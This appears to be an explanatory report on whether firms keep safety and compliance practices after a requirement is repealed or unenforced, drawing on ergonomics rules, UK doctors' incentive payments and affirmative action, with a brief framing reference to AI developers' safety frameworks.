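# Do safety practices persist after the requirement behind them is lifted?

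## What it means to lift a requirement and to keep a practice

Safety regulation requires firms to do things that many would not otherwise do, such as guarding machines, logging cold-store temperatures and reporting injuries. These requirements can end when a legislature repeals them, a court strikes them down or an agency stops checking. Each firm then has to decide which practices to keep, and there are three common views of what firms do. One is that they drop the practices, because they adopted them only under threat. Another is that they keep them, because they have already bought the equipment and trained the staff. The third is that they keep them only where someone else, such as a customer, an insurer or another government, presses for them. The question has come up in workplaces, kitchens, clinics and data protection, and it now applies to the published frameworks in which AI developers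 set out how they will test their most capable models for severe risks.

In this report, a requirement is a duty on a firm that a public authority can enforce with a penalty. Lifting a requirement means any event that ends the duty's force. These events differ mainly in what a firm can infer from them about whether the duty will return. That matters because dropping a practice and rebuilding it two years later may cost more than keeping it.

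### How a requirement ends

Even repeal, which looks like the most final way to lift a requirement, may not rule out a replacement. In November 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, issued an ergonomics standard meant to reduce injuries from lifting and repetitive work. The standard took effect on 16 January 2001, both houses of Congress voted it down in early March, and the president signed the resolution on 20 March, according to OSHA's *Ergonomics Program* (2001), the notice that removed the standard from the federal code. Congress acted under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that also bars an agency from reissuing a rule in "substantially similar" form. But the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2003) lists the breadth of that bar among the Act's unsettled points, and in the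 House debate, which GovInfo reproduces, a supporter of the repeal said that the Labor Secretary intended new rulemaking on ergonomics. An employer in the spring of 2001 could therefore sensibly have expected another rule, probably a lighter one.

A sunset is the expiry of a rule on a date fixed in advance, unless the legislature renews it. The firm knows the date from the start, which affects both how it complies and what it does afterwards. If a rule has three years to run, hiring a contractor can make more sense than buying a machine that lasts fifteen, and the firm then has no machine to keep using when the rule expires.

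When a court invalidates a rule, its reasons determine how the rule can return. An agency that skipped a procedural step can complete it and reissue the rule. If the court held that the agency never had the power to issue the rule, the requirement can return only through new legislation or a reversal by a higher court.

Non-enforcement is unusual because the law itself does not change. In 2025 the Trump administration released letters telling technology companies that they would not be punished for breaching the congressional ban on TikTok, which the Supreme Court had upheld earlier that year (Maine Public, *Constitutional law professor discusses exemption of tech companies from TikTok ban*, 2025). According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, courts rarely treat such promises as binding, and a later administration could almost certainly penalise the companies within a five-year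 limitation period. Price (2017) explains in *Reliance on Nonenforcement* that courts sometimes protect people whom an official told that their conduct was lawful, but generally do not protect people who were told only that nobody would prosecute. Those who accept that kind of invitation "must do so at their peril". A careful firm would therefore assume that non-enforcement makes a penalty less likely, and possibly later, but still possible.

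### Practice, paperwork and progress

A practice is easy to confuse with the record of it. A firm can keep the documents and job titles of a safety programme after it stops doing the work, which is symbolic compliance. It can also carry on with the work but no longer write it down.

It can be hard to tell which has happened, as the case of Scottish family doctors shows. From 2004 the UK paid general practices, most of them small businesses that doctors own, for meeting clinical targets under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Scotland ended the payments in April 2016 but kept collecting some of the data for three years, while England kept paying. The case is less clearly about a requirement than that of a fined employer, because a practice that missed a target lost income but broke no law. Still, it is one of the few settings where researchers could count the same activities before and after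 the change and compare them with those in a neighbouring country.

Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, compared Scotland and England on 16 indicators. Three years after the withdrawal, the recording of care plans for people with serious mental illness was 40.2 percentage points lower in Scotland, relative to England, than earlier trends implied. To earn that payment, a doctor only had to tick a box affirming that a plan existed, with no evidence of its quality. The gap was 1.4 points, and not statistically significant, for heart patients taking aspirin or a similar drug, which electronic prescribing records almost automatically. Some of the unrecorded care plans were presumably never made, but the data do not show how many.

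Maintaining a practice is also different from continuing to improve it. Morales and colleagues separately estimated the immediate change after the payments ended and any later change in trend. In the results for Scotland alone, care planning fell by 30.4 points in the first year, and its yearly trend then worsened by a further 4.4 points. Flu vaccination of stroke patients dropped by 3.5 points at once, with no significant change in its trend. A single before-and-after comparison would not distinguish these two patterns. It would also fail to show when a firm keeps the guards it fitted under the rule but never replaces them with better ones.

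### The retention share

A single number helps in comparing cases. The retention share is the part of a rule's effect that survives the rule:

retention share = (level after − level before) ÷ (level during − level before)

Suppose that 40% of firms followed a practice before a rule, 80% while the rule was in force, and 60% after its repeal. The rule added 40 percentage points and 20 of them remain, so the share of the increase that persisted is one half. A share of 1 means that the whole increase persisted, and a share of 0 means that adoption fell back to its level before the rule.

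In 2001 Brazil imposed an electricity-saving programme on millions of households for nine months. Costa and Gerard (2018), in *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies*, estimated that about half of the reduction in use lasted for at least 12 years after the programme ended. A later abstract of the paper gives the original reduction as 23%, so roughly 11 or 12 percentage points of it persisted. This result may not carry over to organizations, because households have no compliance department that could be closed when a requirement is lifted.

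Any figure for the share that persists needs to include when it was measured, because an effect that looks durable early on may not look durable later. Allcott (2012), working with Todd Rogers, studied letters that compared American households' energy use with that of their neighbours. When the letters stopped after two years, the savings decayed by 10 to 20% a year. If that pace held, between 80 and 90% of the effect would remain after one year and between a third and three fifths after five.

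The share can also be negative, meaning that things ended up worse than before the rule. The Center for Health Journalism's *At Kaiser Permanente, Seeing How Financial Incentives Affect Healthcare* gives figures for an American health provider that paid its facilities to screen diabetic patients for eye disease. Screening rose from 84.9% to 88.1% under the payments and had dropped to 80.5% four years after they stopped, a share of about −1.4. One explanation is crowding out, in which paying or policing people for a task weakens their own motive to do it. In the same source, cervical cancer screening went from 77.4% to 78.0% and then to 74.3%. That gives a share of about −5, mostly because the denominator is only 0.6 percentage points. Where a rule barely changed anything, the share is close to meaningless and the raw levels are a better guide.

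Another problem with the "before" level is that practices often spread without any rule. If the invented practice above had already been gaining 2 points a year before the rule arrived, it would have reached 60% ten years later anyway, and the rule would have contributed nothing to the 60% seen after repeal. Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, therefore compared results under the doctors' scheme with a projection of the earlier trend. On that basis, the median gain from introducing a payment was 6.1 percentage points after one year and only 0.7 after three. This method is also imperfect, because a trend cannot rise forever, and for some indicators the projection exceeded 100%.

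### When a firm keeps a practice

The economics of law enforcement supplies a simple decision rule. Its origin is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats an offender as someone weighing gains against the likelihood and size of a punishment. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, put the deterrent, "as a first approximation", at the probability of punishment times the punishment: a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters like a certain loss of $100. Applied to a safety practice, a firm follows it when

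B + pF ≥ C

where B is the practice's private benefit to the firm, p the chance that the authority detects its absence, F the fine, and C the cost, all over the same period.

Suppose a practice brings a firm a benefit of B = 60 and costs C = 100, and that without the practice the firm has a p = 0.1 chance of a fine of F = 1,000 while the rule is in force. Without the rule, the firm does not adopt the practice, because the benefit is less than the cost. Under the rule, the practice also saves the firm an expected fine of 100, which raises the total benefit to 160, so the firm complies. After repeal, the benefit falls back to 60 and the firm stops. Now suppose that 70 of the 100 was a one-off cost, such as a fence, which the firm has already paid and cannot recover. Continuing the practice then costs only 30, which is less than the benefit of 60, so the firm keeps it after repeal, although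 it would not have started it without the rule.

The same calculation applies when a requirement stays in law but is not enforced. If the whole 100 is running cost, the firm will keep the practice only if the expected penalty is at least 40. With a fine of 1,000, a 4% chance that a later administration will prosecute is enough.

The three views disagree about B and C. Those who expect practices to lapse think that B is small and that most of C recurs every year. Those who expect practices to stay think that most of C was one-off, but their prediction also requires B to be reasonably large. If B were 20, the firm in the example would drop the practice even with the 70 already spent, because 20 does not cover a running cost of 30. Those who think outside pressure decides are making a claim about where B comes from. An insurer's discount worth 40 would raise B from 60 to 100. The firm would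 then keep the practice even if all of C were recurring, but would drop it if the insurer withdrew the discount.

A high retention share may just mean that a rule reached only firms that already had considerable reason to adopt the practice. Suppose B is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across many firms, and each faces a cost of 100, of which 70 is one-off. With an expected fine of 100, all of them comply. After repeal, those with B of at least 30 keep the practice, so the retention share is 0.7. With an expected fine of 50, only firms with B of at least 50 comply, but all of them keep the practice after repeal, so the share is 1. The tougher rule has a lower retention share but leaves 70% of all firms with the practice, compared with 50% under the milder rule.

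The decision rule is crude. It treats a small chance of a large fine as equal to a small but certain loss, which a firm close to bankruptcy would not do. It also holds B fixed, although a firm may discover under a requirement that a practice is worth more than it thought, which would raise B, and crowding out would lower it.

### Four traps in reading the cases

Authorities tend to lift rules where practice is already good. Morales and colleagues point out that, before the Scottish study, research on ending payments under the doctors' scheme had looked at indicators that officials had singled out for removal, some because quality seemed high and stable, others because the care seemed less important. Practice is most likely to persist on the high and stable indicators, so the lack of a decline there is weak evidence about rules in general. Scotland dropped the whole scheme at once, to cut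 bureaucracy, which makes it a fairer test.

Firms also change their behaviour in anticipation of legal changes. Malani and Reif studied how limits on lawsuits affected the supply of physicians in the United States, and found that allowing for behaviour that shifted before the legal change doubled the estimated effect. Ignoring anticipation can make a retention share too high or too low. If firms in the invented example expect repeal and use of the practice falls from 80% to 70% in the rule's last year, a researcher who uses that year as the "during" level calculates a share of two thirds instead of one half. If firms prepare before the rule begins, and the "before" reading is 50% instead of 40%, the share falls to one third. The ergonomics standard is an extreme case. Haynes Boone's *OSHA Ergonomics Rule Repealed* (2001), a law firm's note, mentions a compliance date of October 2001, seven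 months after the repeal, so there was hardly a "during" period to measure.

Records can change even when conduct does not. Recorded injuries and illnesses in US workplaces fell by 35.8% between 1992 and 2003. In *The impact of OSHA recordkeeping regulation changes on occupational injury and illness*, Friedman and Forst (2007) found that the decline steepened in 1995 and again in 2001, coinciding with two changes in how employers had to keep and report their logs. The later change mostly narrowed the definition of a recordable case (Friedman, 2007). Friedman and Forst attributed 83% of the decline, about 2 million cases, to the new recordkeeping. They projected the trend from only three years, 1992 to 1994, across the following nine, so the exact percentage is less reliable than the timing of the changes in slope. In Scotland, recordkeeping probably distorted the figures in the opposite direction.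 Doctors could note a blood pressure reading in free text, where the indicator did not count it, so some of the apparent fall in blood pressure control may only reflect how readings were recorded.

Other rules often stay in place after a requirement is lifted, which can make a practice seem to persist on its own. One study that Morales and colleagues reviewed followed eight indicators for years after their payments ended and found no drop in quality, but a related payment remained for seven of them. For example, doctors no longer earned money for measuring blood pressure in heart patients, but they still earned it for controlling blood pressure, which they could hardly show without measuring it. By contrast, payments for screening for problem drinking in England began in 2008 and ended in 2015, and screening then fell quickly to below its 2008 level.

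## The view that practices lapse because firms comply only when they must

### Why a firm would stop

A safety practice often benefits people other than the firm that pays for it. For example, a factory that treats its waste water pays for cleaner water that people downstream use. Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. In the decision rule above, B can be small for the firm even when the practice is worth a great deal to everyone together.

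Competition makes it harder for a firm to keep up a practice out of conviction. Suppose several firms sell the same product at $50 a unit. Each unit costs $47 to make, including $2 for a practice the law requires, so each firm earns $3 a unit. After repeal, one firm drops the practice and cuts its price to $49. It now earns $4 a unit and takes customers from the others. If the others follow and the price falls to $48, they all earn $3 again, while a firm that still pays for the practice earns $1.

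A firm saves $2 a unit by stopping, whether or not it has rivals, but rivals change who bears the cost of continuing. Under the rule, every firm paid the $2 and customers covered it through the price. After repeal the price falls, and a firm that continues gives up two thirds of its profit. The practice can disappear from the whole industry even though the firms that dropped it earn no more per unit than they did under the rule. Some of them might gladly have kept it if the others had been required to do the same.

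The argument holds only if customers can't see the practice or won't pay for it, and the practice saves the firm little money. It is therefore strongest for pollution and weaker for workplace injuries, because employers bear some of the cost of injuries.

### What strategy scholars expected

After the United States rolled back rules on emissions, clean water and other matters, MIT Sloan Management Review asked a panel of academics who study business strategy and economics whether companies would voluntarily keep to standards close to the original ones. The poll was taken during Donald Trump's first term, probably around late 2019, judging by one panellist's mention of the Justice Department's threats against carmakers that preferred the stricter emissions rules.

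Of the 22 panellists, 14 disagreed or strongly disagreed, 5 were neutral and 3 agreed. Those who disagreed also had a higher average confidence score (8.0) than those who agreed (6.3).

Petra Moser of New York University made the externality argument that each firm does best to save money, pollute and leave others to bear the harm. Meghan Busse of Northwestern University said competition often keeps firms from taking on costly environmental protections "even if they wanted to". Kathleen Eisenhardt of Stanford voted neutral but also expected competition to have this effect. She thought many executives would want to keep following the tougher rules but that rivals would push some to abandon them. Richard Holden of the University of New South Wales suggested a coordinating device, such as an industry standard, as a solution.

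Barry Nalebuff of Yale wrote that firms would not have hired lobbyists to get weaker standards if they had not wanted them. When regulated firms choose which rules are lifted, they are likely to pick the ones they most want to escape, which makes practices seem fragile. The bias runs the other way when authorities lift rules where practice is already good. Not all firms wanted every rollback, though, and the journal noted that many large energy companies and carmakers had opposed some of them.

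The panel voted on companies in general, and hardly any members expected all companies to behave alike. Melissa Schilling of New York University, who strongly disagreed with the prediction with a confidence of 10, still expected some established firms that had already bought the equipment to keep using it. The poll also consists of forecasts about environmental rules, mostly derived from economic theory, so it is fairly weak evidence of what firms do, though it is good evidence of what specialists find plausible.

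### Washington State's ergonomics rule

Evidence from Washington State comes closer to testing this view. The state's workplace safety agency, the Department of Labor and Industries (L&I), surveyed employers before it wrote a rule, while the rule was on the books, and after voters repealed it.

The rule dealt with musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries such as back strain, tendinitis and carpal tunnel syndrome that come from heavy lifting, awkward postures and repeated movements. More than 50,000 workers in the state suffered one every year, according to *Ergonomics and Regulatory Politics* (2007), a history of the rule by Michael Silverstein, a former L&I official. From the 1980s the agency offered employers free training and advice. In the 1990s it also penalised 5 to 10 employers a year for breaching the general duty to keep their workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Of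 about 5,000 employers L&I surveyed in 1998, 60% reported no effort to control the hazards that cause these disorders. Even among those who recognised such hazards in their own workplaces, 40% reported no effort.

L&I adopted the rule on 26 May 2000. Employers had to look for "caution zone jobs", which the rule defined by 14 criteria, such as working with the hands above the head for more than two hours a day. If they found one, they had to provide basic training and examine the job more closely. If the overhead work exceeded four hours a day, the job counted as a hazard, and the employer had to reduce the exposure as far as was technologically and economically feasible. If L&I disputed an employer's view of what was feasible, L&I had to prove its case.

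The agency spread the deadlines over four years from July 2002, starting with large employers in 12 high-risk industries. Hospitals had to start assessing jobs by July 2003 and reducing hazards by July 2004, according to Relias Media's *Washington voters reject preventive ergonomics rule*. In March 2002, Governor Gary Locke postponed enforcement until July 2004 and told L&I to impose no penalties for two years, according to EHS Today's *Washington Voters Repeal Ergonomics Standard*. The duties still stayed on schedule. *Washington state takes aim at ergo hazards*, a trade article from that summer, gave 1 July as the date when obligations began for nursing homes and other high-risk employers.

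Washington voters repealed the rule before enforcement began, approving Initiative 841 by 53.5% to 46.5% on 4 November 2003. The measure's text, preserved in the Washington Revised Code's *RCW 49.17.360* (2005), promised jobs and called the rule "expensive" and "unproven". The state's building industry association had raised $1.4 million for the campaign and spent most of it on television, according to ISHN's *Voters reject Washington state ergo rules*.

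The initiative also barred L&I from adopting any similar rule unless Congress or OSHA, the federal regulator, required one. Congress had voted down OSHA's own ergonomics standard only two and a half years earlier. Washington employers therefore had much less reason than employers in most repeals to keep up a practice in case the requirement returned.

### What employers reported

L&I surveyed employers again in 2001, 2003 and 2005, reaching more than 5,000 workplaces. Michael Foley, a researcher at the agency, and his colleagues compared the results with those from 1998 in the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine* in January 2009. According to a Reuters Health report that month, hazardous exposures fell between 1998 and 2003 in the most dangerous industries, including house-building, sawmills and nursing homes. The number of employers taking protective measures rose between 1998 and 2001.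 After 2003, exposures increased and the growth in protective measures reversed. Foley and his colleagues concluded that reducing hazards was "no longer a priority once the threat of enforcement was gone".

The Reuters account gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it can't show what share of the improvements employers kept. They may have returned fully to their 1998 habits or lost only some of their gains. Carlan, Szymanski and colleagues (2022) summarise the Washington research more mildly in *The Path from Survey Development to Knowledge Activism*, writing that the improvements "did not continue" after repeal. On its own, that phrase could also describe employers who kept their gains but stopped improving.

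Foley and Silverstein (Barbara, also of L&I) compared the 1998 answers with those from mid-2001 in *Impact of the Washington State ergonomics rule on worker exposures* (2003). By mid-2001, more large businesses in high-hazard industries were taking steps, but the time workers spent on 15 risky tasks had not changed. Most of the fall in exposure must have come in the following two years, just before the repeal.

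The differences between employers fit the idea that the rule caused the improvement. L&I had given the earliest deadlines to large employers in the highest-hazard industries, and by 2003 these were the employers that Foley and his colleagues described as "well on the way" to reducing hazards.

### How much weight the surveys can bear

The employers were describing their own conduct to the agency that expected to inspect them. In 2001 and 2003 this gave them a reason to exaggerate their precautions and play down their hazards, which the repeal removed. Franker answers in 2005 could thus have produced the same reversal without any change in workplace practices. The mid-2001 results count somewhat against this explanation, because employers who wanted to look good would presumably have claimed lower exposures as well as more effort, and they did not. Compensation claims would be a useful independent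 check, but an imperfect one, because these disorders often take a long time to develop and claims for them were already declining slowly before the rule.

Foley also had a real conflict of interest, since he worked for L&I, which wrote the rule, and he told Reuters that ergonomic measures work. But L&I first asked its questions in 1998, before it had a rule to defend, and Foley and Silverstein presented the unwelcome finding that exposures had not changed at a public health conference two weeks after the vote.

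A bigger problem with using the case to predict how long practices last is that L&I could not have penalised an employer under the rule before July 2004, so the rule never quite became a requirement in the sense used here. When voters repealed it, the first employers had been under a duty for 16 months, and many others had not reached their first deadline. Few employers would have had time to redesign a production line, or to hire in-house compliance staff with an interest in keeping the practices going. The surveys are decent evidence that firms stop preparing for a rule once it is cancelled, but much weaker evidence about what happens to practices that firms have followed under inspection for ten years.

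Silverstein notes that L&I stopped using the general duty against ergonomic hazards when it adopted the rule in 2000, and resumed after the repeal. An employer was therefore less likely to be fined over ergonomics in 2001 than in 1998, yet more employers were taking precautions. They seem to have been responding to penalties they expected in the future. After the repeal the general duty still applied, but 5 to 10 citations a year across the state was a small threat. A food distributor also challenged L&I's power to use the duty in this way, and the state's Supreme Court did not rule in the agency's favour until October 2006.

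In 2000 employers came under the threat of penalties, but they also got more help, as L&I ran 26 demonstration projects and hundreds of workshops to prepare them for the rule. If this help declined after the repeal, any drop in employers' efforts could be due to losing the help rather than the threat. However, help alone had achieved little before, since 60% of employers were doing nothing in 1998 after more than a decade of it. Some of the effort that employers reported in 2001 may also have been preparation for the short-lived federal standard. The surveys compare different years in a single state, so they cannot separate the effect of the repeal from that of the business cycle.

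### Did competition cause the reversal?

Even if the reversal was real, competition may not explain it. L&I estimated that the rule would cost employers $80.4 million a year and save about $340.7 million, according to Relias Media's *One-size-fits-all ergo rule put to the vote*. If most of that saving went to the employers who took the precautions, a firm that dropped them would have raised its own costs, and rivals that kept them could have undercut it. Spokane Journal of Business' *Dealing with ergonomics rule* cites a study funded by a group of Washington businesses opposed to the rule, which put the cost of compliance at $725 million a year, about nine times the official estimate. If that figure was right, stopping would have saved money even if L&I was right about the benefits.

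Both estimates came from parties to the dispute, and practices could lapse even if the official estimate was closer to the truth. An employer pays for a hoist now and sees fewer back injuries later, if at all. Some of the saving may also go to its competitors. According to Washington L&I's *Industries and Risk Classifications Eligible for Ergonomic Rulemaking* (2025), the state's insurance fund sets base premiums for each class of business, so one employer's good record helps hold down the rate for the whole class.

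Managers may instead have turned their attention to other tasks. Foley and his colleagues wrote about priorities, and a task with a legal deadline tends to get done before one without. Both this explanation and the competition argument predict a lapse, but they differ on what would prevent it. A firm that stops because rivals undercut it needs those rivals to be bound as well, whereas one that stops because nobody is paying attention might continue if a manager had the job of keeping the practice going. Comparing sawmills, which compete with mills in other states, with nursing homes, which compete mostly with their neighbours, could help tell the two explanations apart. If price competition drove the reversal, the sawmills should have been under more pressure to economise even while the rule was in force, and the nursing homes should have felt most of it only after the repeal.

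Some voluntary efforts remained after the vote. The Association of Washington Business, which had fought the rule, announced an ergonomics education programme with a workshop, Relias Media reported. Lori Rosenkopf of the University of Pennsylvania had expected roughly this on the MIT Sloan panel, arguing that self-regulation works better when firms offer it as a substitute for a rule still in force, and that even good-faith efforts become diluted after a rollback. A workshop is much less demanding for employers than a duty to redesign hazardous jobs, and reported exposures still rose.

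### Ergonomics rulemaking since 2023

The ban on new rules lasted almost 20 years. On 20 April 2023, Governor Jay Inslee signed a law ending it, according to Safety+Health's *Washington state's ergonomics bill now law*. The law restored only part of L&I's old power. The 2000 rule covered every industry, but the agency may now regulate only industries or insurance classes with musculoskeletal claim rates more than twice the state average. It may adopt only one rule in any 12-month period, and the first could not take effect before 1 July 2026.

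In October 2024 Washington L&I chose airline ground crews for the first rule. It reports that their claim rate is more than ten times that of the state as a whole. The following month it named fulfilment centres, the warehouses that pack and ship online orders, as next. A year later the agency was still working on the airline rule with a committee of employers and workers, and had not formally begun the warehouse rule. In August 2026 it still listed the airline rule's effective date as undecided. An employer that had kept up its precautions in 2003 in case a new rule came would by then have been waiting for more than 22 years.

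The 2023 law also directs L&I to prioritize technical assistance for the employers most likely to face a rule. Those employers have made little use of it so far, as L&I acknowledged in November 2025. This is consistent with the view that firms act only when they must, although an airline or a large warehouse operator may employ its own ergonomists and not need the state's.

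## The view that practices stay because the investment, staff and routines are already there

The view that practices persist is mainly about firms that, unlike Washington's employers in 2003, have complied with a rule for years. These firms have already paid for the equipment, some of their employees' jobs depend on the practice, and the work has become a habit that continues unless somebody decides to end it.

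### Equipment that is already there

Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky argued that companies would keep the security equipment they already had when, in July 2023, he blocked a quick renewal of the federal anti-terrorism standards for high-risk chemical plants. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that he asked whether companies were "going to run out and tear down their fence" and predicted that "nobody will notice" the expiry, because they had had 20 years to secure their sites.

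He was probably right about the fence. Suppose it cost $200,000, lasts 20 years and needs $2,000 of upkeep a year. Once it is built, the owner will keep it if it is worth more than $2,000 a year, and the cost of taking it down is another reason to leave it up. When it wears out, a new one would cost $12,000 a year over its life, including upkeep but ignoring interest. If the fence is worth $5,000 a year to the owner, a survey soon after the rule ended would find full compliance, because the fence would stay up for the rest of its 20 years, but the owner would not replace it.

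Equipment is also only part of most safety programmes. The chemical plants had been checking employees and contractors against a federal terrorist watch list. Their past investment could not replace access to the list, and a spokesman for their trade association expected losing that access to be the most immediate effect of the lapse.

### Staff with a reason to defend the practice

Many modern rules leave firms to work out how to comply, so firms spend much of their compliance money on staff. *In-House Regulators* (Smith, 2018), an essay in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s Bulletin, gives the example of JPMorgan Chase. The bank increased its control staff from 24,000 to 43,000 between 2011 and 2015, after Congress tightened financial regulation. Its yearly spending on controls rose from $6 billion to about $9 billion.

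Most of the cost of a bank's compliance staff is next year's salaries, so sunk cost does not explain why the bank would keep them. Smith concedes that laying them off would look profitable once the rules were gone, but argues that they are hard to remove for other reasons. They know more about regulation than senior managers do, want to keep their jobs, and can point to every penalty that a regulator still imposes. In February 2018, for example, under an administration that favoured deregulation, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from expanding until it fixed its past failings. A compliance officer at another bank could use that case to defend the department's budget.

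The staff may also have become useful for other work. To run the stress tests that regulators required, banks moved risk data and expertise from trading desks into central risk departments. A bank that closed its central department would have to rebuild the old arrangement, and in the meantime its traders would know less about the risks they were taking. Smith argues that a firm may reasonably keep a structure it would not have chosen, because changing back is expensive. This is a reply to the objection that a bank would have set up the department without a rule if it were worth having. The requirement has turned part of the practice's cost (C in the decision rule) into a one-off cost, and may also have raised its benefit (B).

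Specialists can also find a new purpose for their work. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, required investment advisers to vote their clients' shares in the clients' interest. State Street, like most large fund managers, set up a group to do this. Smith argues that the group later became part of the company's sales effort, using its votes and the "Fearless Girl" statue near Wall Street to show clients that State Street cared about diversity on boards. Smith thinks the group would probably survive if the voting rule were repealed.

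Smith acknowledges that this is a theory illustrated with examples. It predicts only mild, temporary persistence, and it is mainly about departments. Smith expects risk managers to stay after deregulation but to have less power to stop a risky trade, because they can no longer say that the law forbids it. A safety team could likewise keep its staff and its place in meetings but lose most disputes over whether to delay a product.

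### Routines that nobody decides to end

Some practices continue even though no one argues for them. A monthly valve inspection may continue because it is on the maintenance schedule, and to remove it, someone would have to find out why it was there and accept the blame if a valve failed. The time and personal risk may outweigh the saving. Richard Posner, a federal judge and economist whom Smith quotes, observed that deregulation changes managers' incentives but that managers differ in how well they respond.

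The argument works best for cheap practices that one department can carry out alone. If a practice costs millions or holds up a product launch, somebody will question it at every budget round. The argument also assumes that routines run without much attention from managers, and not all of them do.

### Employers that stopped being federal contractors

The best evidence for persistence comes from a hiring rule. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson ordered companies with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" against discrimination. Each year, firms above a modest size had to write a plan for each workplace, identify jobs where they employed fewer minority workers than the qualified local workforce would suggest, and make a good-faith effort to close the gap. The duty applied only while a firm held a contract, so it ended for different employers in different years.

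Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, used this variation to compare about 36,000 workplaces that became contractors and later stopped with workplaces that never had a contract. His data, covering 1978 to 2004, came from annual forms on which larger private employers had to report the race of their staff at each workplace. Before the first contract, the Black share of employees followed the same trend in both groups. At the workplaces that became contractors, it then rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points over five years, and by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract.

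Taken literally, these figures give a retention share of 2. But only about 35% of the workplaces still had contractor status a year after first gaining it, so the first 0.8 points include a good deal of growth from after the duty ended. Miller's estimates of yearly growth are more informative. Just before a workplace lost contractor status, its Black share was rising by about 0.32 points a year relative to the comparison group. Growth then slowed by nearly half, to about 0.17 points a year.

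Preparing for the next contract is unlikely to be the main reason the Black share kept rising at these employers. Smith expects firms to keep compliance staff partly for this kind of reason, and Miller tested for it. About 25% of former contractors that had gone one year without a contract held one the next year. After four years without one, only about 8% did, but the Black share was still rising. It also rose about as fast at workplaces that never won another contract as at those that did. Employers cannot perfectly foresee whether they will win another contract, so this comparison does not rule out preparation altogether.

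Workplaces also tended to shrink after losing their contracts, so the Black share of employees could have risen without any hiring if more white employees left. Miller looked separately at the 43% of workplaces that grew. In those workplaces, the Black share followed a similar path, and the number of Black employees increased.

Miller's preferred explanation resembles the argument about equipment. To comply, employers may have invested in better ways of judging applicants, such as trained personnel staff, job tests and links with schools and employment agencies. If they had relied on hiring friends of existing employees, these methods would have helped them find good Black candidates and would have remained useful after the duty ended. Miller's evidence is indirect because he had no data on hiring methods at the workplaces he followed, though an earlier study found that contractors used more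 such methods than similar employers. He could not rule out that employers had abandoned stereotypes, or that new Black employees had referred their friends.

The study does not show that any particular practice survived, because employers could have stopped writing the annual plans the day the contract ended and still have had a rising Black share of their workforce. Enforcement was also fairly weak. In 2004 the government reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces, and by 2001 it had barred only 43 companies from federal work, out of more than 500,000 that had been contractors since 1972. Employers that made changes under so little pressure may have had their own reasons to continue. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination by private employers, also still applied to all of them.

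Other studies found much smaller effects. Miller reports that Kurtulus (2016), which used one of the same datasets but compared whole firms, found an initial gain of less than 0.1 points that disappeared within about four years of a firm becoming a contractor. He argues that such comparisons understate the effect because they count former contractors as unaffected when the duty had already changed their staff. But the US Census Bureau working paper *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) applied Miller's method to data from 2000 to 2014 and found that gaining a contract had no effect on the employment share or hiring of any minority group. If so, the duty had stopped affecting minority employment well before the government abolished it, and there was little left to retain. Miller's result therefore mainly describes the last decades of the twentieth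 century.

### Compliance offices under Reagan

Other studies looked at the staff already in place. After 1981 the Reagan administration told the agency that enforces the Civil Rights Act in workplaces to bring fewer lawsuits, halved the staff of the office that oversaw contractors, and cut back workplace safety inspections. The laws remained, so this was partial non-enforcement rather than repeal.

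Dobbin and Sutton (1998), in *The Strength of a Weak State*, asked 279 employers in California, New Jersey and Virginia when they had set up various offices between 1955 and 1985. By 1985, about 40% had an equal-opportunity office or officer and over 30% had a health and safety office. Employers kept creating both after 1980, at least as fast as before, and no more than a handful closed any one type of office. Labour relations offices, which no major new law had encouraged, did not spread in the same way, so the pattern was not just a fashion for more departments.

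Dobbin and Sutton think the offices survived because their staff had changed the reasons for having them. Management journals recommended the offices in 1975 as a way to comply with the law, and by 1985 as a way to manage people efficiently. Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, trace how specialists hired to run affirmative action programmes came to defend the same practices as good management of a diverse workforce. In *Inventing Equal Opportunity*, Dobbin (2009) says that many practices became so ordinary that even personnel managers forgot they came from civil rights law. He also notes that there was no evidence that the programmes stopped discrimination, so a business rationale can sustain a practice whether or not it works.

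The survey counted offices but did not measure what they did, so its results cannot distinguish a busy safety department from symbolic compliance. Only employers that still existed in 1985 could answer, and they answered from memory, so they could easily have forgotten an office that opened in 1974 and closed in 1979.

The results for safety offices also don't quite fit the theory. Congress passed the safety law in 1970, but in Dobbin and Sutton's statistical model, the rate at which employers created these offices rose significantly only after 1980. The idea may have taken ten years to spread, or something else may have caused the rise. One possible cause is that companies increasingly tied executives' pay to the share price, which made executives more afraid of the publicity after an accident.

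### When the government changed sides

Under Johnson's order, contractors risked a penalty if they had no affirmative action plan. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He also told agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no diversity programmes that violated anti-discrimination law, which exposed them to a penalty if they did.

Contractors' later behaviour is a poor test of whether practices last after a requirement ends if contractors also face a new threat for continuing them. Suppose a hiring practice is worth 60 to a contractor and costs 30 a year to run. After a simple repeal, the contractor keeps it. If the contractor also sees a 5% chance that the practice will lose it a contract worth 1,000, the expected loss is 50, the total cost rises to 80, and the contractor stops. Observers might conclude that the practice had depended on the old rule, when the new threat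 had ended it. A contractor that openly continued despite the threat would be much better evidence that practices persist.

Company statements from this period are also hard to interpret, because a company could delete the word "diversity" from its annual report and still advertise every job and use the same interview questions. In the 1980s specialists protected their programmes by calling them diversity management, and in 2025 the safest course was to drop that name too.

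### How far hiring resembles safety

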